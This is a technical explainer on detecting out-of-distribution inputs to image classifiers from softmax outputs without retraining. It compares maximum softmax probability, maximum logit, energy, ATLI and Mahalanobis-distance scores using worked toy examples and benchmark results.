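# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by decomposing softmax outputs, without retraining

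## The softmax score and its two terms

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input does not resemble a model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and truck, will assign one of those classes even to a picture of an apple. This happens because its output layer divides a total probability of one among only those ten classes, often assigning most of it to a single class.

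An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In practice, OOD nearly always means that the input belongs to none of the training classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car shown to an animal classifier. They count a blurry photo of a dog as ID, since "dog" is still the right answer.

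A detector adds the missing option of rejecting an input as unknown. It computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system keeps the classifier's answer; otherwise, it rejects the input. (Some papers flip the sign so that high scores mean OOD, which makes no substantive difference.) The threshold has to come from ID data because nobody can in advance collect a representative sample of all the OOD inputs the system might meet. The usual practice, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) follows, is to choose a threshold that accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

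Post-hoc methods compute the score from an already trained classifier without changing its parameters. They therefore take little compute and usually preserve the classifier's accuracy on its original task. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, every post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 kept the base network's accuracy of 95.06%, while methods that retrain the network changed it, in one case lowering it to 91.16%.

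Two measures of detector quality recur throughout the literature. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose four ID images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, and two OOD images score 0.95 and 0.60. The ID image scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how a detector performs at any particular threshold. FPR95 measures performance at one threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

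Both figures depend heavily on which OOD inputs the tester chooses. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use pictures of other objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD inputs, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD inputs. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes are varied, they could not cleanly separate near from far by meaning. They sorted those test sets by how difficult they were for detectors, so the "near" label on ImageNet partly reflects what detectors could do in 2023.

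### From feature to probability

Consider, as an example, a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and horse. The many layers before the last one reduce an image to a list of numbers, the feature h. Real features have hundreds or thousands of entries, but here h has three, and for one image h = (2, 1, 0).

The last layer is linear. Each class k has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k, and the network computes for each class a logit

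z_k = w_k·h + b_k,

which is large when the feature points the same way as that class's weights. Let the weight vectors be (2, 1, 1) for cat, (0, 2, 1) for dog and (1, −1, 1) for horse, with all biases zero. The logits are then 5, 2 and 1.

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

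The exponentials of 5, 2 and 1 are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for horse, so cat, whose logit is three higher than dog's, gets a probability close to 1.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is that top probability, 0.936 in the example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and called it maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

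They argued for MSP while acknowledging that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence. The exponential grows so fast that a small increase in a logit changes the output a lot, so the output is rarely close to uniform, even for nonsense inputs. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class received an average probability of 91%. MSP still detected this noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits received even higher probabilities and a detector only needs the probabilities to differ between ID and OOD inputs.

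Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a strong early result, an AUROC of 95% with CIFAR-10 as the training set and photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset as the OOD inputs. Separating scenes from small objects would count as far-OOD detection today. In the same paper, MSP did much worse on closer inputs. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, it separated newswire from weblog text with an AUROC of only 61%.

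Later, larger tests confirmed the warning. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured 85.23% for MSP on far-OOD inputs and 76.02% on near-OOD inputs. MSP nonetheless remains a standard baseline. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, still describe it as the de facto default, as does *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

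### Splitting the score in two

Taking logarithms turns the division inside the softmax into a subtraction. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, z_max, so

log MSP = z_max − LSE(z), where LSE(z) = log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The first part, z_max, is the class term, and the second, LSE(z) (log-sum-exp), is the normalising term. The logarithm preserves order, so log MSP ranks inputs exactly as MSP does and gives the same AUROC and FPR95.

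MSP depends only on the gap between the two terms, LSE(z) − z_max, and this gap is bounded. A sum of K exponentials is at least as large as its largest member and at most K times as large, so LSE(z) lies between z_max and z_max + log K. The gap is therefore at most 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand, however large the logits are.

The gap between the two terms stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount. Adding a constant c to each logit raises the class term by c. It also multiplies every exponential by e^c, which raises the normalising term by c, so c cancels in the subtraction. For the logits (5, 2, 1), the class term is 5, the normalising term is about 5.07, and MSP is about 0.936. Adding 4 to each logit gives (9, 6, 5), with terms of 9 and about 9.07, and MSP is again about 0.936. In the three-class network, a second image with the feature (2, 1, 4) produces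 these higher logits, because all three classes give the third entry of the feature the same weight.

Liu and colleagues objected to MSP because of this cancellation. They argued that training tends to make both terms larger for ID inputs, so each carries a signal and the subtraction removes much of it. (They wrote the identity in terms of energy, which is −LSE(z).) To illustrate this, they picked two images and ran them through a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ID image had an MSP of 1.0 and the OOD image, a house number, had 0.99, a difference too small for a useful threshold. Their normalising terms were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

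One chosen pair shows only that such cases exist, and ID and OOD inputs probably don't usually differ by a pure shift. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) observed in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the average logit is often similar for the two groups. In their plots for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, ID inputs had a higher top logit and lower remaining logits, while OOD inputs had flatter logits with about the same average.

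Ordinary training also tends to limit how much the average logit can vary. For each training image, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss with respect to w_k is (p_k − y_k)h, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both p_k and y_k sum to one over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. Ignoring biases, the average logit is the dot product of this sum with h, divided by K, so a small sum leaves it little room to vary. Training therefore tends to shrink components like the shared third weight in the toy network.

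MSP can go wrong even when the average logit is fixed. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, pointed to classifiers with many similar classes, where a familiar image may have two or more plausible classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets the logits (4, 4, −8), with two breeds tied at the top, and an OOD image gets (2, −1, −1). Both sets average zero. MSP is 0.50 for the dog and 0.91 for the OOD image, so MSP ranks them the wrong way round, while the class terms, 4 and 2, rank them correctly. The dog's MSP is low because the second breed's high logit increases the normalising term. MSP falls both when it is unclear which class an image belongs to and when it is unclear whether the image belongs to any class, so MSP alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

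MSP depends on the length of the feature, although van den Bergh and colleagues list it among the scores that ignore length. Their reason is that the softmax keeps only relative differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit preserves those differences, but scaling up the logits increases them. If the feature doubles in length and keeps its direction, and the biases are zero, logits of (5, 2, 1) become (10, 4, 2) and MSP rises from 0.936 to 0.997. The paper's own appendix derives, for any chosen probability level, a feature length beyond which the leading class's probability must exceed that level. An OOD input with a long feature can therefore have a very high MSP even if the feature points only roughly towards a class.

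### What a detector can do with the split

MSP loses information by reducing many logits to one probability, as just described, but the last linear layer has already lost some. A logit depends only on the part of h that lies along the weight vectors. If the toy feature had a fourth entry to which every class gave zero weight, changing that entry would not change any logit. A network with 512 feature entries and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions in which h can change without affecting the logits. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot common to all scores that use only the logits.

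Post-hoc detectors intervene at different points in the computation. The most direct change is to use only one of the two terms as the score, either z_max or LSE(z), which is the negative of the energy. Both are sensitive to the overall level of the logits, and neither needs training data.

A detector can also rewrite the class term as geometry. With the bias set aside, the logit is an inner product, and an inner product has two familiar forms:

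w_k·h = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k

w_k·h = ½(‖w_k‖² + ‖h‖² − ‖h − w_k‖²)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and θ_k is the angle between the feature and the weight vector. In both forms, a logit can be large because the feature is long. It can also be large because the angle is small (first form) or because the feature is close to the weight vector (second form). A detector that scores by the angle or the distance alone drops the contribution of length. Many distance methods also replace the weight vector with the class mean μ_k, the average training feature of class k.

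Another option is to use differences between logits, such as the average gap between the top logit and the rest. Like the softmax, this gap doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. But it isn't capped at 1, so it can still separate two inputs whose MSPs are both practically 1.0. The remaining option is to measure the part of the feature that the logits don't capture and add that measurement to a logit score.

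These choices can disagree even on the two toy images, both of which the network labels "cat":

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature h | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 4) |
| Logits | (5, 2, 1) | (9, 6, 5) |
| MSP | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Class term, z_max | 5 | 9 |
| Normalising term, LSE(z) | 5.07 | 9.07 |
| Average lead of the top logit | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Distance from h to the cat weight vector | 1 | 3 |
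| Angle between h and the cat weight vector | 24° | 37° |

The two images have the same MSP and the same average lead. Either term alone rates the second image as more familiar, because its logits are higher. Distance and angle rate the first image as more familiar, because its features lie closer to the cat weight vector and point more nearly along it. The algebra can't show which result is right, because that depends on where real ID and OOD features lie.

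*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) also decomposes confidence into a numerator and a divisor, but it trains a modified classifier with a separate output branch for each instead of splitting the outputs post-hoc.

### The clustering assumption

Most scores built on distance or angle assume that ID features lie near a centre or direction belonging to their class, and that OOD features do not. Training gives a reason for the first assumption, because the loss pushes each training image's feature towards its own class's weights and away from the others. Nothing in ordinary training enforces the second. The training data contains no OOD inputs, and where their features land depends on the network and the kind of input. The second assumption is least reliable for near-OOD inputs. If a fox produces the same feature h as a dog, every score computed from h is the same for both animals.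 van den Bergh and colleagues likewise point out that no post-hoc step can separate known and unknown classes whose features overlap.

Detectors rely on the assumption to different degrees. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance to the nearest class mean, is among those that rely on it most. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between detectors, describes the method as fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class, with the same covariance for all classes, so every class should form a cloud of the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these strong assumptions with nearest-neighbour scores, which use the distance to the closest training features. These scores work with clusters of any shape, or with several clusters per class, provided that OOD features fall in emptier regions.

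Scores based on angle require only that features of one class share a direction, so their lengths can vary freely. Scores based on distance to the weight vectors require the clusters to lie near those vectors. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) reports that ID features tend to gather there, and that a detector built on this works without complete neural collapse, the state late in training in which the features of each class converge on their mean.

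The maximum logit requires the least in this respect. A class's features could be spread over a wide region with no clear centre, and the score would still work as long as ID features reached further along their own class's weight vector than OOD features did along any class's weight vector.

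## The maximum logit and the energy score

The simplest alternatives to MSP each keep only one of its two terms. The maximum logit score is the class term, z_max, and the energy score uses the normalising term, LSE(z).

### The maximum logit

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, where MSP can be low simply because a familiar image fits several similar classes. Many of ImageNet-1K's thousand classes closely resemble others, while the ten classes of CIFAR-10 look quite different from one another.

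For a ResNet-50 convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, replacing MSP with the maximum logit lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD test sets from 41.3% to 35.8%. AUROC rose from 80% to 87% on textures, but only from 75% to 77% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs.

The average gain was larger when the training set was Places365, which contains 365 kinds of scene. Average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but much of that increase came from computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. The OOD inputs most like the training classes were photographs of 69 other kinds of scene. On these, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 was close to 90% for both scores.

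On CIFAR-10 the two scores were nearly equal, at 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit. This fits the explanation about lookalike classes, although CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in other ways too. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly. For each class, they averaged the softmax outputs of the validation images that the network assigned to it, which gave a template of how probability normally spreads. They scored a new input by how closely its softmax output matched the nearest template. If the network splits a dog photograph's probability among the usual breeds, the photograph matches a template well despite its low MSP. On ImageNet this method averaged an AUROC of 88.7%, against 87.2% for the maximum logit, and on Places365 the two tied. So the softmax output contains useful information about familiarity that MSP discards by keeping only the largest entry.

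The maximum logit also suits tasks where several labels can be correct at once. For a street scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog, a multi-label classifier should produce three large logits. On COCO, a standard multi-label dataset, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 90.3%, and applying a softmax to the logits to compute MSP lowered this by 19.6%. The average logit did little better than chance, at 55.5%.

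MSP behaves similarly in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. It tends to drop along the border between two familiar objects because either label is plausible there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the maximum logit can stay level across the border. In their test on driving scenes, with motorcycles, trains and bicycles as the OOD objects, using the maximum logit instead of MSP reduced FPR95 from 24.5% to 14.0%.

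### The energy score

Liu and colleagues took the term "energy" from energy-based models, which assign each input a number that should be low for familiar data and high for unfamiliar data. For a classifier, they defined it as E = −LSE(z). The detector uses −E as its score so that familiar inputs score higher.

The general definition of energy is E = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T), where T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, −E approaches the maximum logit. When T is very large, −E is close to the average logit plus a constant. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that FPR95 got worse as T rose, so they recommended T = 1. This would be expected if the average logit carries little information about familiarity, as the multi-label result suggests.

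Their case for the score begins with training. For a training image of class y, the cross-entropy loss is

−log p_y = LSE(z) − z_y.

Liu and colleagues argue that minimizing the loss lowers the energy of training images overall. Reducing LSE(z) lowers the loss but raises the energy. However, the loss also pushes z_y up, which lowers the energy because z_y is usually the largest contribution to LSE(z).

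A short calculation shows when they are right. Suppose a small gradient step of size η could move the logits directly. It would raise the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lower every other logit by ηp_k. To first order, LSE(z) would then change by

η(p_y − Σ_k p_k²).

The sum of squared probabilities is never more than the largest probability, so the change is zero or positive whenever the network already ranks the correct class first. In the toy example, with probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 and "cat" as the correct answer, the change is about 0.057η. For a misclassified image, the change can be negative. If the correct class has probability 0.1 and a wrong class has 0.9, the change is −0.72η and the energy rises.

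Networks usually classify most of their training images correctly by the end of training, so the argument holds for most of the training data. It is only approximate, because real training changes weights that all images share. It also doesn't cover OOD inputs, whose logits may rise too, so only experiments can show whether ID inputs end up with lower energy than OOD inputs.

If they do, both terms are higher for ID inputs, which is why Liu and colleagues objected to MSP's subtraction. They compared a CIFAR-10 image with a house number from the SVHN dataset. The two had almost equal MSPs but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Because z_max = log MSP − E, their maximum logits were about 11.19 and 7.10, so the maximum logit separates the images just as well. The example supports using the level of the logits, but gives no reason to prefer energy to the maximum logit. Liu and colleagues also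 argue that energy tracks how probable an input is, but this needs assumptions that classification training doesn't enforce.

### Results on CIFAR

Liu and colleagues tested the score on a WideResNet, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

| OOD test set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
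| Places365 (scenes) | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

Average FPR95 fell by 18 points, the result given in the paper's abstract. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on Textures and on SVHN, the dataset the example house number came from.

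The two metrics can disagree because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while FPR95 depends on one threshold. Suppose there are 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. Detector A ranks 17 of the ID images above every OOD image and the other three above only four OOD images. To accept 19 ID images, it must also accept six OOD images, so its FPR95 is 60%. Its AUROC is 91%. Detector B ranks ten ID images above every OOD image and the other ten above only seven. At the same acceptance rate for ID images, it accepts three OOD images, so its FPR95 is 30%, but its AUROC is lower, at 85%.

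MSP probably behaves like detector A here. It gives very low scores to a few ID images that fall between two classes, such as an animal that could be a cat or a dog, and accepting 95% of ID images means accepting most of these. Energy doesn't lower their scores for being ambiguous, so its threshold can exclude more OOD images. But it also ranks some OOD images with large logits above many ordinary ID images, which lowers AUROC. On this evidence, energy is the better choice for a user who must accept 95% of ID images, but it may not be for one who can reject more of them, at least when the OOD images are textures or house numbers.

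With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the energy score reduced average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised average AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. About three-quarters of the FPR95 reduction came from the cropped LSUN images, where FPR95 fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. On SVHN the metrics disagreed in the opposite direction, with AUROC improving from 71.44% to 73.99% while FPR95 worsened slightly from 84.59% to 85.82%.

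### What energy adds to the maximum logit

The negative energy is the maximum logit plus a correction that depends on the other logits:

−E = z_max + c, where c = log(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_max)),

and the sum runs over every class except the predicted one. This correction is the gap between the two terms, so it ranges from almost 0, when one logit dominates, to log K, when all K logits are equal. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the same bound for any temperature, with T log K as the upper limit, and describe negative energy as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit.

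The correction can't reverse the order of two inputs whose maximum logits differ by more than log K, so the two scores can rank inputs differently across a much larger gap in maximum logits with a thousand classes than with ten.

The correction c is also exactly −log MSP. If two inputs have the same maximum logit, energy therefore ranks the one with the less confident prediction as more familiar, while MSP ranks it as less familiar. The formula z_max + λc connects all three scores. Setting λ = 1 gives energy, λ = 0 gives the maximum logit, and the ranking approaches that of MSP as λ goes to −∞.

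Whether a positive λ helps depends on why the other logits are high. Suppose a dog photograph gets a logit of 6 for each of ten similar breeds, an OOD image gets a single logit of 7, and all other logits are too low to matter. The maximum logit ranks the OOD image as more familiar. Energy ranks them correctly, because the ten breeds together give the dog photograph a score of 8.30, compared with about 7 for the OOD image.

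Now suppose that an ID image has one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0, while an OOD image has one logit of 7 and 999 logits of 1.5. The maximum logit correctly scores the ID image higher, but energy scores it lower, at 8.29 against 8.63, because the OOD image's many slightly raised logits add up. The second case resembles the flatter OOD logits that Liang and colleagues observed.

Real classifiers fall on both sides. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores on six ImageNet-1K classifiers. The first three in the table below are convolutional networks, and the others are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, both averaged over six OOD test sets. The last column is ATLI, the method the paper proposes.

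| Classifier | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ATLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.70 / 77.82 | 74.76 / 80.26 | 73.90 / 86.06 | 78.68 / 71.31 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.64 / 74.95 | 83.17 / 66.39 | 83.61 / 64.33 | 84.14 / 65.40 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.87 / 56.76 | 79.06 / 55.93 | 75.96 / 63.70 | 87.14 / 44.27 |
| ViT | 85.85 / 45.21 | 83.21 / 39.92 | 81.38 / 40.86 | 90.60 / 32.31 |
| Swin | 83.68 / 54.19 | 83.56 / 47.94 | 82.18 / 48.67 | 88.30 / 43.97 |
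| Eva | 87.98 / 40.88 | 87.58 / 36.63 | 86.92 / 34.78 | 92.28 / 29.43 |

Adding the correction to the maximum logit improved both metrics on MobileNetV3. It lowered AUROC on the other five classifiers, including by three points on EfficientNetV2, and raised FPR95 by almost six points on ResNet-50d. By AUROC, MSP ranked first, the maximum logit second and energy third on five classifiers, and the order was reversed on MobileNetV3. By FPR95, however, the maximum logit beat MSP on every classifier except ResNet-50d.

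More recent tests show a similar split. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports AUROCs of 92.09% for energy, 91.86% for the maximum logit and 87.13% for MSP on RegNet, a convolutional network. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the AUROCs were 70.70% for energy, 75.92% for the maximum logit and 79.78% for MSP. But *CORE* reports a much smaller gap for a ViT-B/16, with 79.3% for energy, 80.4% for the maximum logit and 79.9% for MSP. The two papers used different OOD images, and their ViT-B/16 networks may also have been trained differently. Knowing the architecture is therefore not enough to predict how much the correction will lower the AUROC.

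### Choosing which logits to use

Shijo and colleagues concluded that each classifier needs its own choice of extra logits. They sorted each input's logits from largest to smallest and measured how well each position separated ID from OOD inputs. On Eva, the 190th and 900th largest logits did about as well as the maximum, but the second and the 350th were much less useful. On ResNet-50d, though, the 350th worked well. They plotted results for several OOD sets only for Eva. The useful positions were similar across those sets, which suggests that they depend more on the classifier than on the kind of OOD input.

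Energy can't make much use of such a pattern. It gives every extra logit a positive sign, and the exponential gives most of the weight to those near the top. ATLI (adaptive top-k logits integration) instead computes

z′₁ + (1/|M|) Σ s_i z′_i,

where z′_i is the i-th largest logit after standardisation, which subtracts the average for that position in the training data and divides by the standard deviation. M is the set of chosen positions, and the sum runs over it. The sign s_i is +1 if the logit in that position tends to be higher for ID inputs and −1 if it tends to be lower.

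Choosing positions and signs requires examples of OOD inputs, which a post-hoc detector normally doesn't have, so Shijo and colleagues make artificial ones. Half are blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are features they draw from the unlikely outer regions of a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. They rank the positions by AUROC minus FPR95 on these examples and keep the best 10%, or 100 positions for ImageNet.

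ATLI averaged an AUROC of 86.86% and an FPR95 of 47.78% over the six classifiers, compared with 81.89% and 54.51% for the maximum logit. It improved on the maximum logit by both measures on every classifier, though plain energy had a slightly lower FPR95 than ATLI on MobileNetV3. Setting up ATLI with 1,000 training images gave almost the same averages as using 100,000.

Performance depends heavily on which artificial examples are used. With the Gaussian features alone, AUROC on ResNet-50d fell to 51.43%, close to chance, whereas the blended images alone gave 78.89%. It is less clear how much it helps to choose positions separately for each classifier. Using the 10th to 80th largest logits for all six gave an average AUROC of 86.75%, almost the same as the adaptive version, although FPR95 was worse at 50.20%. The fixed range had a slight advantage in that comparison, because Shijo and colleagues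 picked it after seeing results on real OOD images.

The choice of sign has clearer support. When all the logits were used, a negative sign throughout worked better than a positive one on ResNet-50d but worse on MobileNetV3. The paper sets the signs by experiment and doesn't explain why classifiers differ.

### Large logits as evidence of familiarity

The maximum logit and energy scores both assume that ID inputs produce larger logits than OOD inputs. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) suggests why this often works. As *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) summarises it, logits measure how familiar an object is, so unfamiliar objects get small logits. A low score then reflects a lack of familiar features rather than the detection of new ones. An OOD input can still get a large logit if it has enough familiar parts or if its feature vector is long, and both scores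 will miss it.

A single threshold also doesn't account for differences in typical maximum logits between classes. Guarrera and colleagues found such differences in the CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues had used, so a threshold that rejected 5% of ID images overall rejected a much larger share of some classes than of others. If the classes it rejects most often become more common after deployment, false alarms increase even without new kinds of objects. Guarrera and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Gursoy and Mansard instead subtract each class's average logit before computing energy. They recommend this as one part of a combined detector, not as a replacement for ordinary energy.

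A detector using either score stores no class means or training features, so it can't tell whether an input's feature lies near those of the class it predicts. Like all logit scores, both also miss changes along directions in feature space that the last layer ignores. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *FEVER-OOD* that energy may barely change along some other directions too. Moving a feature by a distance d along the one that the layer scales least changes the logit vector by only σ_min·d, where σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value of the weight matrix.

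Their remedy requires retraining with a smaller feature layer or an added penalty that increases σ_min. With ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the FPR95 of an energy-based method from 39.98% to 35.93%.

However, ignored directions probably don't explain the energy score's poor results on ViT-B/16. That network has 768 feature entries and a thousand ImageNet classes, so its last layer need not ignore any direction. ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature entries, so its last layer must ignore at least 1,048 directions. Yet Gursoy and Mansard measured an AUROC of 82.68% for energy on ResNet-50, twelve points higher than on ViT-B/16.

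## Mahalanobis distance and the density behind the softmax

A detector that stores a summary of the training features can check whether a new feature lies near them. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known detector of this kind. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, in units of the cloud's spread. The statistical model behind the detector also shows what the class term and the normalising term leave out.

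### A Gaussian model of the features

The model assumes that the features of each class k follow a Gaussian distribution, a cloud that is densest at the class mean μ_k and thins out around it. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely features spread in each direction. The clouds therefore have the same shape and size and differ only in position. The density of class k at a feature h is

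p(h | k) = C exp(−½D_k²), where D_k² = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

D_k is the Mahalanobis distance from h to the class mean, and C is a constant that is the same for every class. Multiplying out the square gives

−½D_k² = μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k − ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h.

The first term is linear in h and the second does not depend on h, so together they have the form of a logit. Let π_k be the proportion of ID inputs that belong to class k, and set

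w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k and b_k = −½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k.

With z_k = w_k·h + b_k, as before,

π_k p(h | k) = C exp(z_k) exp(−½hᵀΣ⁻¹h).

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class k by dividing this expression by its sum over all classes. C and the last factor appear in every term, so they cancel. What remains is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the softmax. The sum in the denominator is the density of ID features at h, whatever their class, and its logarithm is

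log p(h) = LSE(z) − ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant.

A classifier can ignore the quadratic term ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h because it is the same for every class. A detector can't, because it is exactly what separates the normalising term from the log density. The same quantity separates the class term from the Mahalanobis distance. If all classes are equally common, and the logits omit the shared log π_k, then

−½ min_k D_k² = z_max − ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h.

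Under this model, subtracting the quadratic term turns the maximum logit into a Mahalanobis score and the energy score into a log density. The same correction doesn't change MSP, because the log of MSP is the difference between these two scores and the quadratic term cancels.

### An example in one dimension

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, illustrate the problem with two classes whose features are single numbers. The class means are 2 and −2, and both variances are 1. If the classes are equally common, the formulas above give weights of 2 and −2, with a bias of −2 for both classes, so the logits are 2h − 2 and −2h − 2.

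| Feature h | Logits | MSP | Energy score, LSE(z) | Squared distance to nearest mean | Log density, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, −2) | 0.5000 | −1.31 | 4 | −1.31 |
| 2 | (2, −6) | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (6, −10) | 1.0000 | 6.00 | 4 | −2.00 |
| 10 | (18, −22) | 1.0000 | 18.00 | 64 | −32.00 |

A feature at h = 2 sits exactly on a class mean, while one at h = 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearer mean. MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score all rank h = 10 as more familiar than h = 2. The squared Mahalanobis distance gives the opposite ranking, since it is 64 at h = 10 and 0 at h = 2. At h = 10, subtracting the quadratic term of 50 from the normalising term of 18 gives a log density of −32. ID features are about 80 trillion times less dense there than at h = 2.

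Real networks can behave the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, almost always make high-confidence predictions far from the data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading logits change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and MSP approaches 1.

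In that last region the feature h also changes linearly. If the logits grow, h must grow too, so the quadratic term increases with the square of the distance travelled, while the logits increase only linearly. The Mahalanobis distance therefore grows without limit, and a detector that uses it eventually rejects the input.

The theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the data, but images can't go that far because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that this limit rules out arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem explains why nothing in the softmax prevents confident errors, but not how often photographs of unknown objects cause them. Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that lowers confidence far from the data.

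### The detector step by step

To set up the Mahalanobis detector, the user runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class to get the class means. The user then subtracts from each training feature the mean of its class and computes a single covariance matrix from all the differences. For a new input, the detector computes the squared distance D_k² to every class mean and uses the negative of the smallest as the score. The user sets the usual threshold, which accepts about 95% of ID inputs. In the one-dimensional example, this threshold accepts features whose smallest squared distance is at most about 3.4.

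The covariance matters when features spread more in some directions than in others. Suppose features have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another. A feature three units from its class mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it is offset along the first axis and 9 if it is offset along the second, although the ordinary distance is the same. Lee and colleagues found that, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance detected OOD images better than either the ordinary distance or MSP.

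The detector can be slow when there are many classes. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that the computation per image is proportional to the number of classes times the square of the feature length. With a ResNet-50 and a thousand classes, they measured 65 milliseconds per image for a later variant, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for a score that uses only logits. The derivation above suggests a faster way to compute the basic version. The quadratic term is the same for every class, so it can be computed once per image, and the rest is an ordinary linear layer.

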